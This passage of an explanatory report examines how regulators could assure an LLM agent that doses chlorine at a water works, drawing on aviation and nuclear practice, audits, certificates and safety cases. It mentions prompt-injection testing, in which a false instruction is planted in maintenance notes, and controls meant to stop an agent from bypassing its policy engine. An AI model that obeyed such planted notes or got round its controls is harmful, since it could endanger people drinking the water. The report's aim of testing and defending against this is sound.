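| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Independence here means that someone other than the person who produced the work verifies it. The verifier can be a colleague in the same company, so the requirement is weaker than ONR's demand for a team outside the supplier.

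DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software at any level. Butler and Finelli's calculations showed that nobody can test software for long enough to demonstrate that it meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures. Regulators accept disciplined development in place of a measured failure rate, which leaves vendors without a rate to quote, but aviation's good safety record suggests that this approach has worked fairly well.

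Much of the discipline consists of tracing. Suppose the chlorine interlock were a program that had to meet Level A:

1. The system requirement is to stop the dosing pump when chlorine is too high.
2. A more detailed requirement tells the programmer to stop the pump if the reading exceeds 3.5 mg/l or somebody presses the stop button.
3. One line of code does this.
4. Tests check that line against the requirement.

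The developer has to be able to trace every requirement to code and tests, and every line of code back to a requirement. If a line has no matching requirement, the developer has to remove or explain it.

Level A also requires tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough for the interlock. The pump should run at 3.0 mg/l with the button untouched, stop at 3.6 mg/l with the button untouched, and stop at 3.0 mg/l with the button pressed. If the programmer had forgotten the button, the third test would fail.

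### Why tracing fails for a trained network

Now suppose the works wants a small neural network to estimate how much chlorine the river water will use up. Its inputs are the water's cloudiness, its temperature and the river's flow. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and replaces a negative result with zero:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Here x₁ to x₃ are the inputs, w₁ to w₃ are the weights and b is a constant. During training, software adjusts the weights and constants until the network's estimates match the works' past records as closely as possible.

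The code for this formula is easy to trace to a single requirement, which is to multiply, add and remove negative values. Two tests, one with a positive sum and one with a negative sum, can exercise both of its branches. A developer could therefore meet the usual coverage targets with a few tests, even if the network's estimates were very inaccurate.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which the tracing doesn't explain. No requirement gives a reason for one weight to be −0.083 instead of 0.12. Engineers could not write such requirements in advance, because they use training when they don't know how to express the task as rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) makes this point in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, writing that passing requirements down from system to component may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, which cannot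 be separated from the data and the training process.

### Learning assurance

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), EASA saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a system trained on samples would perform adequately on new data. EASA has since developed the idea in a series of non-binding concept papers.

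For the chlorine network, the work could go like this:

1. **Define the conditions of use.** Engineers state the ranges of cloudiness, temperature and flow for which they will make claims. This description is called the operational design domain.
2. **Check the data.** The records have to be correct and cover the whole domain. Ten years of records contain about 120 storms, but perhaps only four of them came when the water was below 5°C. The engineers then have to collect more cold storms or exclude cold water from the domain.
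3. **Train the network and test it on other data.** The engineers keep 30 storms out of the training and use them only for the test.
4. **Test its robustness.** They change each sensor reading by its normal measurement error and check that the estimate doesn't jump.
5. **Check the installed version.** The plant's computer may round numbers more coarsely than the computer used for training.
6. **Monitor it in use.** If the river leaves the stated ranges, the works switches to the backup pump and its fixed dose of 2.5 mg/l.

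*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post by mefby, explains EASA's latest draft to general readers. It says EASA treats the operational domain, meaning the conditions a system was built for, as a "proxy" for tracing outputs to requirements. An engineer who can't say which requirement produced an output can at least show that the system was working within those conditions.

An outsider can easily check much of this evidence. For example, an inspector who knows nothing about neural networks can count the cold storms in the records. But learning assurance doesn't remove the problem of small samples. Suppose the works sets the dose by adding 0.7 mg/l to the network's estimate. An underestimate of more than 0.5 mg/l would then put the residual below 0.2 mg/l. If the network makes no such error in the 30 test storms, the 3/n rule supports only the claim that the failure rate is below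 1 in 10. The works would still need fixed limits or a backup system to cover the remaining risk.

EASA also divides AI by the part that people play:

| Level | What the AI does | In a water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Cleans up sensor records |
| 1 | Supports a person who decides | Recommends a dose |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Changes the dose while an operator supervises and can override it |
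| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention at the time | Changes the dose alone overnight |

The dosing agent most likely belongs at Level 3. A vendor could argue for Level 2 because someone in the control room can override the agent, but EASA says simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs a workable role, including training, alerts and a way to recover from mistakes. An operator who had to check a request every seven minutes, day and night, would hardly have a workable role.

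Engineers assess how much harm a failure could do separately from these levels, and greater harm calls for more evidence. According to mefby, EASA's draft would let a system that clearly makes flying safer overall meet an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless its failure would be catastrophic. This resembles the argument that an agent should get credit if it doses better than the staff do. EASA would cap the credit at one step, so applicants would still have to provide evidence even if the benefit were large.

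### How far the aviation rules have got

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the high-risk requirements of the EU AI Act. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

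These specifications are generic, and a second proposal is supposed to fit them into the rules for particular parts of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026, but as of September it had not done so. An applicant today can use the first proposal to see where EASA is heading but can't claim to comply with a finished rule.

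EASA's concept papers have gone further than its proposed rules. A draft of the third issue, published in June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge). EASA (2026) says Level 3 could allow operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA is thus considering systems that act alone, but this draft is far from approving one.

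Industry is writing its own standard, jointly numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, to give developers of machine learning for aircraft something comparable to DO-178C. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have worked on it since forming a joint committee in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and slides from the open-source safety project ELISA, *AI-based Tooling* (2026), gave the end of 2026 as the planned date.

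EUROCAE also planned a separate report on what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027, according to its committee page, *WG-114*. A vendor who advertises an agent as "ED-324 ready" is relying on an unfinished standard that may not cover the agent's type of learning.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, which does not create requirements. The FAA wants to start with lower-risk uses, learn from them and build on existing aviation safety processes. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. An applicant can test the same version of a learned AI that will fly, but learning AI needs further assurance that it stays safe as it changes.

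An LLM agent does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. Its model may have fixed weights, but the agent can store notes in its memory and read them later, so its behaviour can change without retraining. The works could make the agent easier to assess by clearing its memory at fixed times and keeping its instructions and documents under version control.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report (2026) by American researchers on a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to use and certify AI and machine learning with confidence, even though they show promise for flight control and collision avoidance.

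### Systems that have come close to approval

ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend, is the nearest thing to a learned system with a long approval history. The FAA has issued approval requirements for equipment that uses it. Programmers modelled how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assigned penalties to collisions and needless alerts. A computer then calculated the best advice for each situation and stored the results in large tables, so the programmers did not write the advice themselves as a list of rules.

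ACAS X shows that aviation regulators can accept behaviour that a computer worked out, provided that the result is fixed and can be examined. Its developers ran huge numbers of simulated encounters, analysed parts of the logic mathematically and tested the system in flight. However, ACAS X was not trained on examples, so it isn't machine learning in the usual sense.

Researchers have tried replacing the tables in a version for drones with neural networks. The tables took up about 2 gigabytes, while the 45 small networks trained to imitate them took up less than 3 megabytes. In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented a program called Reluplex, which proved properties of these networks for whole ranges of inputs. One property was that a network would not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close ahead and approaching.

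A proof like this is much stronger evidence than a test, because it covers every value in the range. The proofs were possible partly because each network had only 300 units and five numerical inputs, and engineers could state the dangerous situation in numbers. The works could ask for a similar proof that its chlorine network never estimates less than 1.0 mg/l when the river is very cloudy. Nobody can produce such a proof for an LLM that has billions of weights and reads operators' notes. The drone networks were research prototypes, so the proofs do not show that a regulator would have approved them.

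EASA said in its 2023 *AI Roadmap 2.0* that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements a regulator writes for a novel feature that the ordinary rules don't cover. Other applicants would learn a good deal about the evidence EASA expects by reading the special conditions for a learned system.

A learned system that spots other aircraft would be a much easier case than a dosing agent. It would do one job using camera images, and the pilot could check its output by looking out of the window. If it missed an aircraft, the pilot could still use today's other ways of avoiding a collision.

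### Do any of these provisions reach LLM agents?

EASA's proposed rules stop at Level 2, so they would not cover an LLM agent that acts alone. According to the blogger mefby, the June 2026 draft goes further by explicitly including LLMs, and would allow off-the-shelf models subject to strict limits on how critical the function is and a careful evaluation of performance. One blogger's reading of a draft is too weak a basis for a vendor's product plans. At EASA's own conference in September 2026, LLMs were still presented as a subject of research.

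Learning assurance also requires evidence that a company buying an LLM can rarely supply. The applicant has to show how the developer chose the training data and whether the data represent the conditions of use. LLM developers seldom disclose their full training data, and very little of it would concern the river at the works. The applicant could still test the finished agent against its own river records, but the evidence would again be weak because the sample is small.

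LLMs have a more promising route into aviation as tools for engineers. EASA says that a tool may not need qualification, its term for approving a tool's use, if people fully and independently verify its outputs. An LLM that drafts test cases could fall under this rule if engineers check every case. If they use the drafts unchecked in safety-related work, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Checking a draft test is also far easier than checking a dose during a storm, because engineers have more time.

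The nuclear regulators' paper covers LLM agents, because it defines AI broadly and mentions generative language models. But it imposes no duties and provides no method for approving an agent. The table compares how nuclear and aviation regulators would probably treat three proposals if they regulated the works.

| Proposal | Nuclear regulators | Aviation regulators |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM agent sets the dose alone | Region four, so a simpler system has to contain its failures | Level 3, outside the proposed rules |
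| A small network estimates chlorine use, and simple software limits the dose | Most of the credit goes to the limits | Learning assurance could support the network, and the limits would reduce the harm it can do |
| An LLM drafts tests that engineers check in full | Acceptable if the checking is robust | May need no qualification |

The sectors differ most in how they would assess the small network. A nuclear assessor would ask whether the plant stays safe when the network is wrong, and might give it no credit for being right. An aviation assessor would be more willing to count good evidence about its data and training. The aviation approach lets a useful network do more, but it requires the regulator to judge whether 120 storms represent a river well enough. A state drinking-water office with no machine-learning specialists would probably find the nuclear approach easier to apply, because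 its inspectors already know how to test a limit on a pump.

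## What does a certificate or an audit report cover?

A state office with no machine-learning specialists may prefer to rely on someone else's examination of an AI agent. If a vendor calls its chlorine-dosing agent "certified and independently audited", it could mean a certificate for the product, a certificate for the way the company manages AI, or an accountant's report on the company's controls. A company can obtain any of these without anyone measuring the chlorine levels the agent produces.

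| | Product certificate | Management system certificate | Audit report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Certificate for a model of pump | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2, type 2 |
| Who issues it | A certification body or a regulator | A certification body | A firm of accountants |
| What they examine | Samples of one version, and its design documents | A sample of procedures and records, plus interviews | A sample of occasions when each control should have worked |
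| Effect of a new AI model | The certificate does not cover the new version until the certifier approves it | Usually none, if the company followed its own procedure for changes | The report still covers the past period, but not the new model |
| Meaning for the dosing agent | This version met a technical standard | The vendor has a process for managing AI risks | The vendor's stated controls worked during the period |

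### Product certificates

In the US, the works' dosing pump would probably be certified to NSF/ANSI/CAN 61, a standard for equipment that touches drinking water. The certifier tests whether the pump's materials release harmful substances. The certificate is good evidence that they don't, but a certified pump could still deliver twice the intended dose.

The agent itself can't be certified yet because there is no standard specifying how well an agent must dose water. The interlock could get a SIL certificate, but ISO and IEC are still drafting their specification for AI near safety functions. The EU's CE mark would not substitute for a certificate, because the provider of an infrastructure system does its own assessment.

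The vendor could seek a security certificate under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for IT products. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a survey in which certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. If the vendor replaces its model every six months, the certifier might finish examining each one at about the time the vendor withdraws it. Certifying the policy engine alone would make more sense, because the vendor can keep the same engine when it changes models.

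### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it checks its performance. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from the Indian body that oversees certifiers, reproduces the rules for auditing organisations against the standard. Auditors first read the organisation's documents to decide whether it is ready for the second stage, when they check whether it follows its policies and procedures. They return at least once a year and audit the whole management system again in the third year.

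Suppose the vendor's procedure is to test each new model in 20 simulated storms. The auditors pick three releases and find complete records for all 60 storms. The vendor has followed its procedure, so it keeps its certificate. But by the 3/n rule, 20 storms without a failure support only the claim that a model fails in fewer than 15% of storms. The auditors also have to check that the vendor has identified the controls it needs for its risks, so a good auditor might object that 20 storms are too few, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum.

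Certifiers have to write on each certificate that it does not authorise anyone to label products. A vendor that displayed the certification mark on the agent's login screen would probably break the rules, because buyers could think the agent had passed a test.

Certified companies must report some changes without delay, such as new owners, new sites or major changes to the management system. NABCB's examples do not include a new AI model. The vendor could therefore replace its model six times in three years and keep the same certificate.

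A regulator should also check the certificate's scope. Each certificate gives the version of a "statement of applicability", which defines that scope. If the scope includes only the vendor's customer service chatbot, the certificate is no evidence about the dosing agent.

### SOC 2 reports

American certified public accountants issue SOC 2 reports under the rules of their professional body, the AICPA. A SOC 2 report is an opinion, which the reader has to weigh. Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that it is not a certification.

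According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a type 2 report includes the company's description of its system and its written statement that its controls were well designed and worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor gives an opinion on those statements and lists the tests and their results. A type 1 report covers only the design of the controls, on a single date.

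The auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's criteria and the company's own commitments to its customers. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but not physical safety. The AICPA is revising them, and the audit firm KPMG expects the new version to deal with AI.

Suppose the vendor hosts the policy engine and promises to check every dose request against rules that the works has approved. An auditor could test that promise like this:

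1. Pick 60 dose changes at random from the controller's log for the year, since the engine's own log would omit any that bypassed it.
2. Find the engine's decision for each change and compare it with the rules in force that day.
3. Check that an authorised person approved every change to the rules.

If everything matches, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the engine ran all year, but the sample could still miss a short failure. If somebody had switched the engine off for one day, a random sample of 60 would include a change from that day only about 15% of the time. Rerunning all 73,000 requests would be better, and tamper-evident logs make that practical.

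None of these steps requires the auditor to know how much chlorine the river water uses up. The vendor could keep its promise to enforce the approved rules even if those rules let the residual fall too low in a storm. The auditor would notice a mistyped cap only if the approval record or the vendor's description contained the right figure.

If the vendor promised to keep the residual between 0.2 and 4.0 mg/l, an auditor could also judge whether the rules were good enough to do so, but would need help from a water engineer. Vendors will probably avoid such a promise because they do not control the river.

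The vendor can also leave its suppliers' controls out of the report, so if it rents its LLM from another company, the regulator may need a separate report on that company. SOC 2 reports are meant only for people who understand the system and its risks. That can include a regulator, but not a water office that asked for the report because it lacked this knowledge.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

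Auditors distinguish two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state an opinion directly, for example that the controls worked effectively in all material respects. A SOC 2 report gives this level. Reaching it at the works would require something like the 60-request test.

Limited assurance takes less work. The auditor might ask the night shift whether the engine had ever been down, and check the monthly counts of refused requests for anything unusual. The auditor then concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the controls had failed. An auditor who looked at very little could honestly write the same sentence, so the reader needs to know what the auditor did.

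Neither level corresponds to a failure rate. "Reasonable assurance" that the engine worked cannot go into a SIL calculation as 95% or 99%.

Some auditors may also be doing less than they should. In May 2026 the AICPA warned of SOC 2 reports that had identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Such work does not meet professional standards. The AICPA now advises accountants who review other firms' work to compare several reports, often about five, when they see warning signs. A regulator with SOC 2 reports from two vendors that share an auditor can make the same comparison in an afternoon.

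### Who checks the certifiers?

An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or NABCB in India, examines whether a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent, partly by watching the certifier's auditors at work on a client's premises. Accreditation is a good reason to trust a certifier's methods, but the accreditation body does not examine the dosing agent.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. According to NABCB's checklist, each auditor needs at least four years' experience in IT or data protection, at least one year's experience related to AI systems, which may count toward the four, and 24 hours of training in this kind of audit. Each must also know the processes and risks of the client's sector. An audit team could meet these requirements without a process safety engineer, so a regulator should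 ask who was on the team.

Other rules protect the auditors' independence. A certifier may not advise a client on managing AI or risk, or carry out the client's internal audits. The people who carried out the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. A client may withhold confidential material such as source code, but the audit cannot take place if the certifier needs that material to audit the management system adequately.

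UKAS gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI, the British standards and certification company (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, November 2025). In September 2025, six other certifiers were close to UKAS accreditation and 12 more were applying, so vendors will have many certifiers to choose from.

### British plans for AI assurance

In its September 2025 roadmap, the British government considers three ways to raise the quality of outside assessment: certifying the individuals who do it, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. The government chose to start with individuals because it thinks the standards for the other two are too immature. It also worries that certifying a method now would imply a consensus that doesn't exist. Its evidence that quality is a problem includes a report suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing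 AI may use measures that could cause harm.

Under the UK government's plan for AI assurance, a consortium is to write a code of ethics and a list of the skills that assessors need. The government also promised £11 million for new assessment methods. It has an economic motive, since it hopes the British market for AI assurance will grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to over £18.8 billion by 2035. The government left certification of AI products out of the plan. If the plan works, a water regulator will find it easier to hire a competent person to examine an AI dosing agent, but will not get a list of approved agents.

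According to the roadmap, no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. That gap narrowed in August 2026, when UKAS accredited PECB to certify people who set up or audit AI management systems (PECB, 2026). PECB sells these certificates.

In its December 2026 paper *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, the technology trade body techUK recommends continuous monitoring in place of one-off assessments. This would help with agents, whose models can change between annual audits.

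techUK also wants suppliers to reuse evidence from one buyer to the next, which would save its members money. That is sensible for a proof about a policy engine but risky for a storm test, unless the buyers treat similar water. The paper asks the government to map where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it. It would leave regulation to the existing sector regulators. The map would be useful whatever one thinks of the rest, since a regulator can't inspect an agent it doesn't know about.

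CREST, a non-profit body whose members include security testing companies, launched an accreditation in 2026 for firms that test the security of LLM systems. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* explains that buyers previously had no independent way to check whether a tester understood attacks such as prompt injection. Professional Security quotes CREST's chief executive as saying that its members asked for the scheme. Those members stand to gain from it because accreditation helps them win work.

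An accredited tester should know to put a false instruction in the works' maintenance notes and check whether the agent raises the dose. The tester's report would be useful evidence about that attack. The accreditation covers only the tester's skills and methods, so a vendor whose agent fails the test can still truthfully advertise that an accredited firm tested it. Singapore planned a similar scheme for 2026, run by a government agency's foundation, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

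### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

The vendor normally chooses and pays its certifier or auditor, and the certifier pays the accreditation body. Defenders of this arrangement point out that the company that profits from the product bears the cost, and that a certifier caught selling easy passes could lose its accreditation. ISO's rules also require certifiers to show that financial pressure does not compromise their impartiality.

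A strict assessor may lose clients to a lenient one. Accountants have raised a related concern about software companies that sell SOC 2 audit tools and promise faster, cheaper reports. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that an auditor's independence is at risk if a deal with such a company limits the auditor's freedom to set the scope, obtain evidence or report faults.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are appointed, paid and checked affects what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In a trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described in 2013, some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than those hired by factories to report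 falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The trial changed the appointment, payment and checking together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

A regulator could copy this by charging vendors a fee and appointing the assessor itself. The regulator would have to know enough to choose a good assessor, which is hard for a small water office. It would still depend on the vendor for access to the agent and its records.

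### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulation relies even more on the manufacturer. The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to approve designs and test results on the agency's behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay their salaries.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. A new system called MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down automatically when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

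The final report of an inquiry by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, but the investigators found no evidence that they had told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents with this authority perceived undue pressure.

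The US Transportation Department's inspector general found a related failure in 2020. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at low speed and move the tail surface further, but did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some FAA flight test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers said they did not. A dosing agent's vendor could cause the same problem by widening the agent's permitted range after an assessor had finished.

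Supporters of delegation argue that the maker's engineers know the product best. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In January 2020, an official advisory committee supported keeping delegation, and commercial flying had become very safe while the FAA used it. Government staff can come under pressure too. The House investigators described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

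When Congress changed the law in December 2020, it still let the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. But it required the FAA to approve each of those employees, made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, and introduced penalties for interfering with the employees' work.

For LLM agents, the vendor's advantage in expertise is probably even larger, so a water regulator will have to delegate some of the testing. It could let the vendor run the 3,000 simulated storms but choose several hundred of them itself and keep those secret until the test. It could also ask for the chlorine readings from every storm instead of a summary. An inspector can check from the readings whether the residual fell below 0.2 mg/l without knowing anything about the model that chose the doses.

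## How is the evidence combined into a case that a regulator can test?

When the operator of the water works asks for permission to use the agent, it may have a certificate for the interlock, an analysis of the policy engine's rules, chlorine readings from 3,000 simulated storms and several months of logs. Each of these supports a different claim, and unless the operator explains how they fit together, the regulator has to guess. In some industries the operator has to give that explanation in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

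### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Engineers also state the context, and some record defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. The table uses the chlorine interlock as an example.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | The interlock keeps chlorine below 4.0 mg/l |
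| Evidence | Something that establishes a fact | In a test, the dosing pump stopped when the reading passed 3.5 mg/l |
| Argument | The reason why that fact supports the claim | Chlorine enters only through the pump, so it stops rising when the pump stops |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim should hold | This pump, this pipe and normal flow |
| Defeater | A reason why the argument might fail | Chlorine solution could siphon through the stopped pump |

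An engineer can remove this defeater by stopping the pump and measuring whether any chlorine still enters the water. If some does, the works can fit an anti-siphon valve and repeat the test. If engineers can't remove a defeater, they have to change the design or make a weaker claim.

People easily leave out the argument because the evidence seems convincing by itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published example in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. If the works did this with the interlock, the claim that chlorine enters only through the pump would go unwritten, and nobody would think to look for a siphon.

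It helps to have outsiders look for defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides a general template for recording them, and its team held two workshops on defeaters with British defence staff and experts from the US and Germany.

### Where regulators ask for one

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. According to Risktec's *Regulatory reform*, accidents at chemical plants in Flixborough, England, in 1974 and Seveso, Italy, in 1976 led to the spread of safety cases to other hazardous sites. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

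These laws set a broad goal and leave the operator to show how it meets that goal. Other regulators prefer fixed rules, such as the US chlorine limits or the list of objectives for aircraft software. An inspector can quickly check whether an operator meets a fixed rule, and the rule is the same for every operator. But nobody yet knows enough about dosing agents to write good fixed rules for them. A water regulator could therefore keep its fixed limits on chlorine and ask for a safety case about the agent.

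Aviation has been divided on assurance cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) cites a NASA report describing them as the most suitable basis for certifying increasingly autonomous systems, but notes that EASA's guidance on machine learning did not explicitly mention them at the time.

### Methods for systems that learn

AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case for one machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a part of the safety argument, and AMLAS supplies a pattern to fill in for each part.

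Much of the method consists of translating a hazard into something developers can measure. In one of its examples, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct positions. The network that analyses camera images must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. The small network that estimates how much chlorine the river water will use up could be required never to underestimate by more than 0.5 mg/l. AMLAS allows a less demanding requirement if other equipment that doesn't use machine learning also protects against the hazard.

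AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so the operator and regulator must agree on that first. It also focuses mainly on networks that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. A utility that rents an LLM could not complete the stages on data and training, for the same reason it would struggle with EASA's learning assurance.

A second York method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues issued version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* in July 2026. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage method for complex but known operating conditions. SACE therefore suits the river, which has years of records, better than the maintenance notes the agent reads. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*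 (2026) warns that designers may not know a system's full environment in advance. Both York methods are guidance, and operators don't have to follow them.

UL 4600 is an American standard for safety cases about autonomous vehicles. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) contrasts it with the organisation's traditional safety standards. UL 4600 contains long lists of topics for designers to consider. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* warns that the lists are not exhaustive and that a safety case may be unacceptable even if it meets every requirement. The standard is for systems that move, though UL expects later standards to adapt it to specialised uses. A vendor could use its lists for a dosing agent but could not sensibly claim that the agent complies with the standard.

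Developers of the most advanced AI models have also used the term "safety case" since 2024. Feakins and colleagues object that these cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with tests as one part of the evidence. The safety case for the works should therefore begin with design decisions, such as letting the agent control only two quantities.

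### A safety case for the dosing agent

The operator's original claim was that the agent will not cause water outside the safe chlorine range to reach customers. A regulator can test this only if it includes a rate. Suppose they agree on at most one case of excess chlorine in 1,000 years and one case of too little in 100 years. They tolerate too little chlorine more often because federal law already allows up to four hours below 0.2 mg/l. The two rates add up to 0.011 a year, so the top claim becomes:

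> At this works, with the listed versions of the agent and its rules, the agent will cause water outside 0.2 to 4.0 mg/l to reach customers no more than once in 90 years.

Four claims support it:

- **Hazards.** Engineers have found the important ways in which the agent could cause bad water.
- **Too much chlorine.** The interlock stops the dosing pump in time, whatever the agent requests.
- **Too little chlorine.** A monitor starts the backup pump in time, whatever the agent requests or fails to request.
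- **Continued validity.** Staff will notice if an assumption behind these claims stops being true.

For excess chlorine, the operator does not have to show how often the agent is wrong, because the interlock has its own sensor and breaks at most once in 1,000 years.

The argument about too little chlorine needs more premises. Suppose the works limits the agent to one 5% cut an hour and sets the monitor's threshold at 0.48 mg/l. If the agent could make a cut every seven minutes, the water already in the pipe could contain as little as 0.07 mg/l of chlorine when the backup pump starts. The claim therefore depends on the policy engine enforcing the hourly limit and on the agent having no way to bypass it.

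The claim also depends on the river using up no more than 2.0 mg/l of chlorine, and no faster than the monitor's calculation assumes. The claim therefore has four premises: the backup system works, the engine enforces the limit, no command bypasses it, and the river stays within these bounds. If the regulator is 95% sure of each, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%, because the four 5% chances of being wrong can add up to 20%. This is a good reason to keep the number of premises small.

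The table matches each kind of evidence to a claim and lists one defeater and a check that would remove it. In practice, engineers would list many more defeaters.

| Evidence | What it supports | A defeater | The check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Engineers know how the agent could cause bad water | They missed a link between two safeguards | A second team repeats the analysis with night-shift operators |
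| Certified interlock | It prevents excess chlorine | It stops the pump after bad water has already left | Engineers overdose test water with the outlet closed and time the stop |
| Monitor and backup pump | They prevent too little chlorine | A flood uses up more than 2.0 mg/l | Engineers dose samples from the worst floods and compare the records |
| Analysis of the policy rules | The agent can make only one 5% cut an hour | The works is running different rules | The controller accepts commands only if attestation matches the analysed rules |
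| Proof of mediation | All the agent's commands pass through the engine | The vendor's remote connection also reaches the controller | An inspector traces every connection and login, then tries them |
| Staged trials | The agent rarely needs the backup pump | The simulated river differs from the real one | The agent runs for a year without control, and engineers compare its choices with real storms |
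| Human approval | The agent resumes control only when conditions are safe | Operators approve by habit | A supervisor submits unsafe requests in drills and counts the refusals |
| Logs | Staff notice when an assumption fails | Logging stops during a storm | A separate alarm sounds when a minute passes without an entry |

The missed link in the first row could be a flaw in this design. If the interlock stops the dosing pump, untreated water enters the pipe and takes 20 minutes to reach the chlorine sensor, so the monitor starts the backup pump 20 minutes too late. Each safeguard could pass its own test without revealing this flaw, because it lies in how they work together. The works can fix it by making the interlock start the backup pump as it stops the main one, and should then test the two safeguards together.

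Staged trials and human approval have fairly small roles here. The trials show whether the agent is useful and how often the works will need the backup. A person has to decide when the agent may take over again after the backup has run, which happens rarely enough that they have time to check the river first. The operator does not need anyone to approve 200 requests a day.

### The case without the interlock

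Suppose the works removes the interlock, the monitor and the backup pump, but keeps the policy engine, the API wrapper and the tamper-evident logs, the three things vendors often offer as proof.

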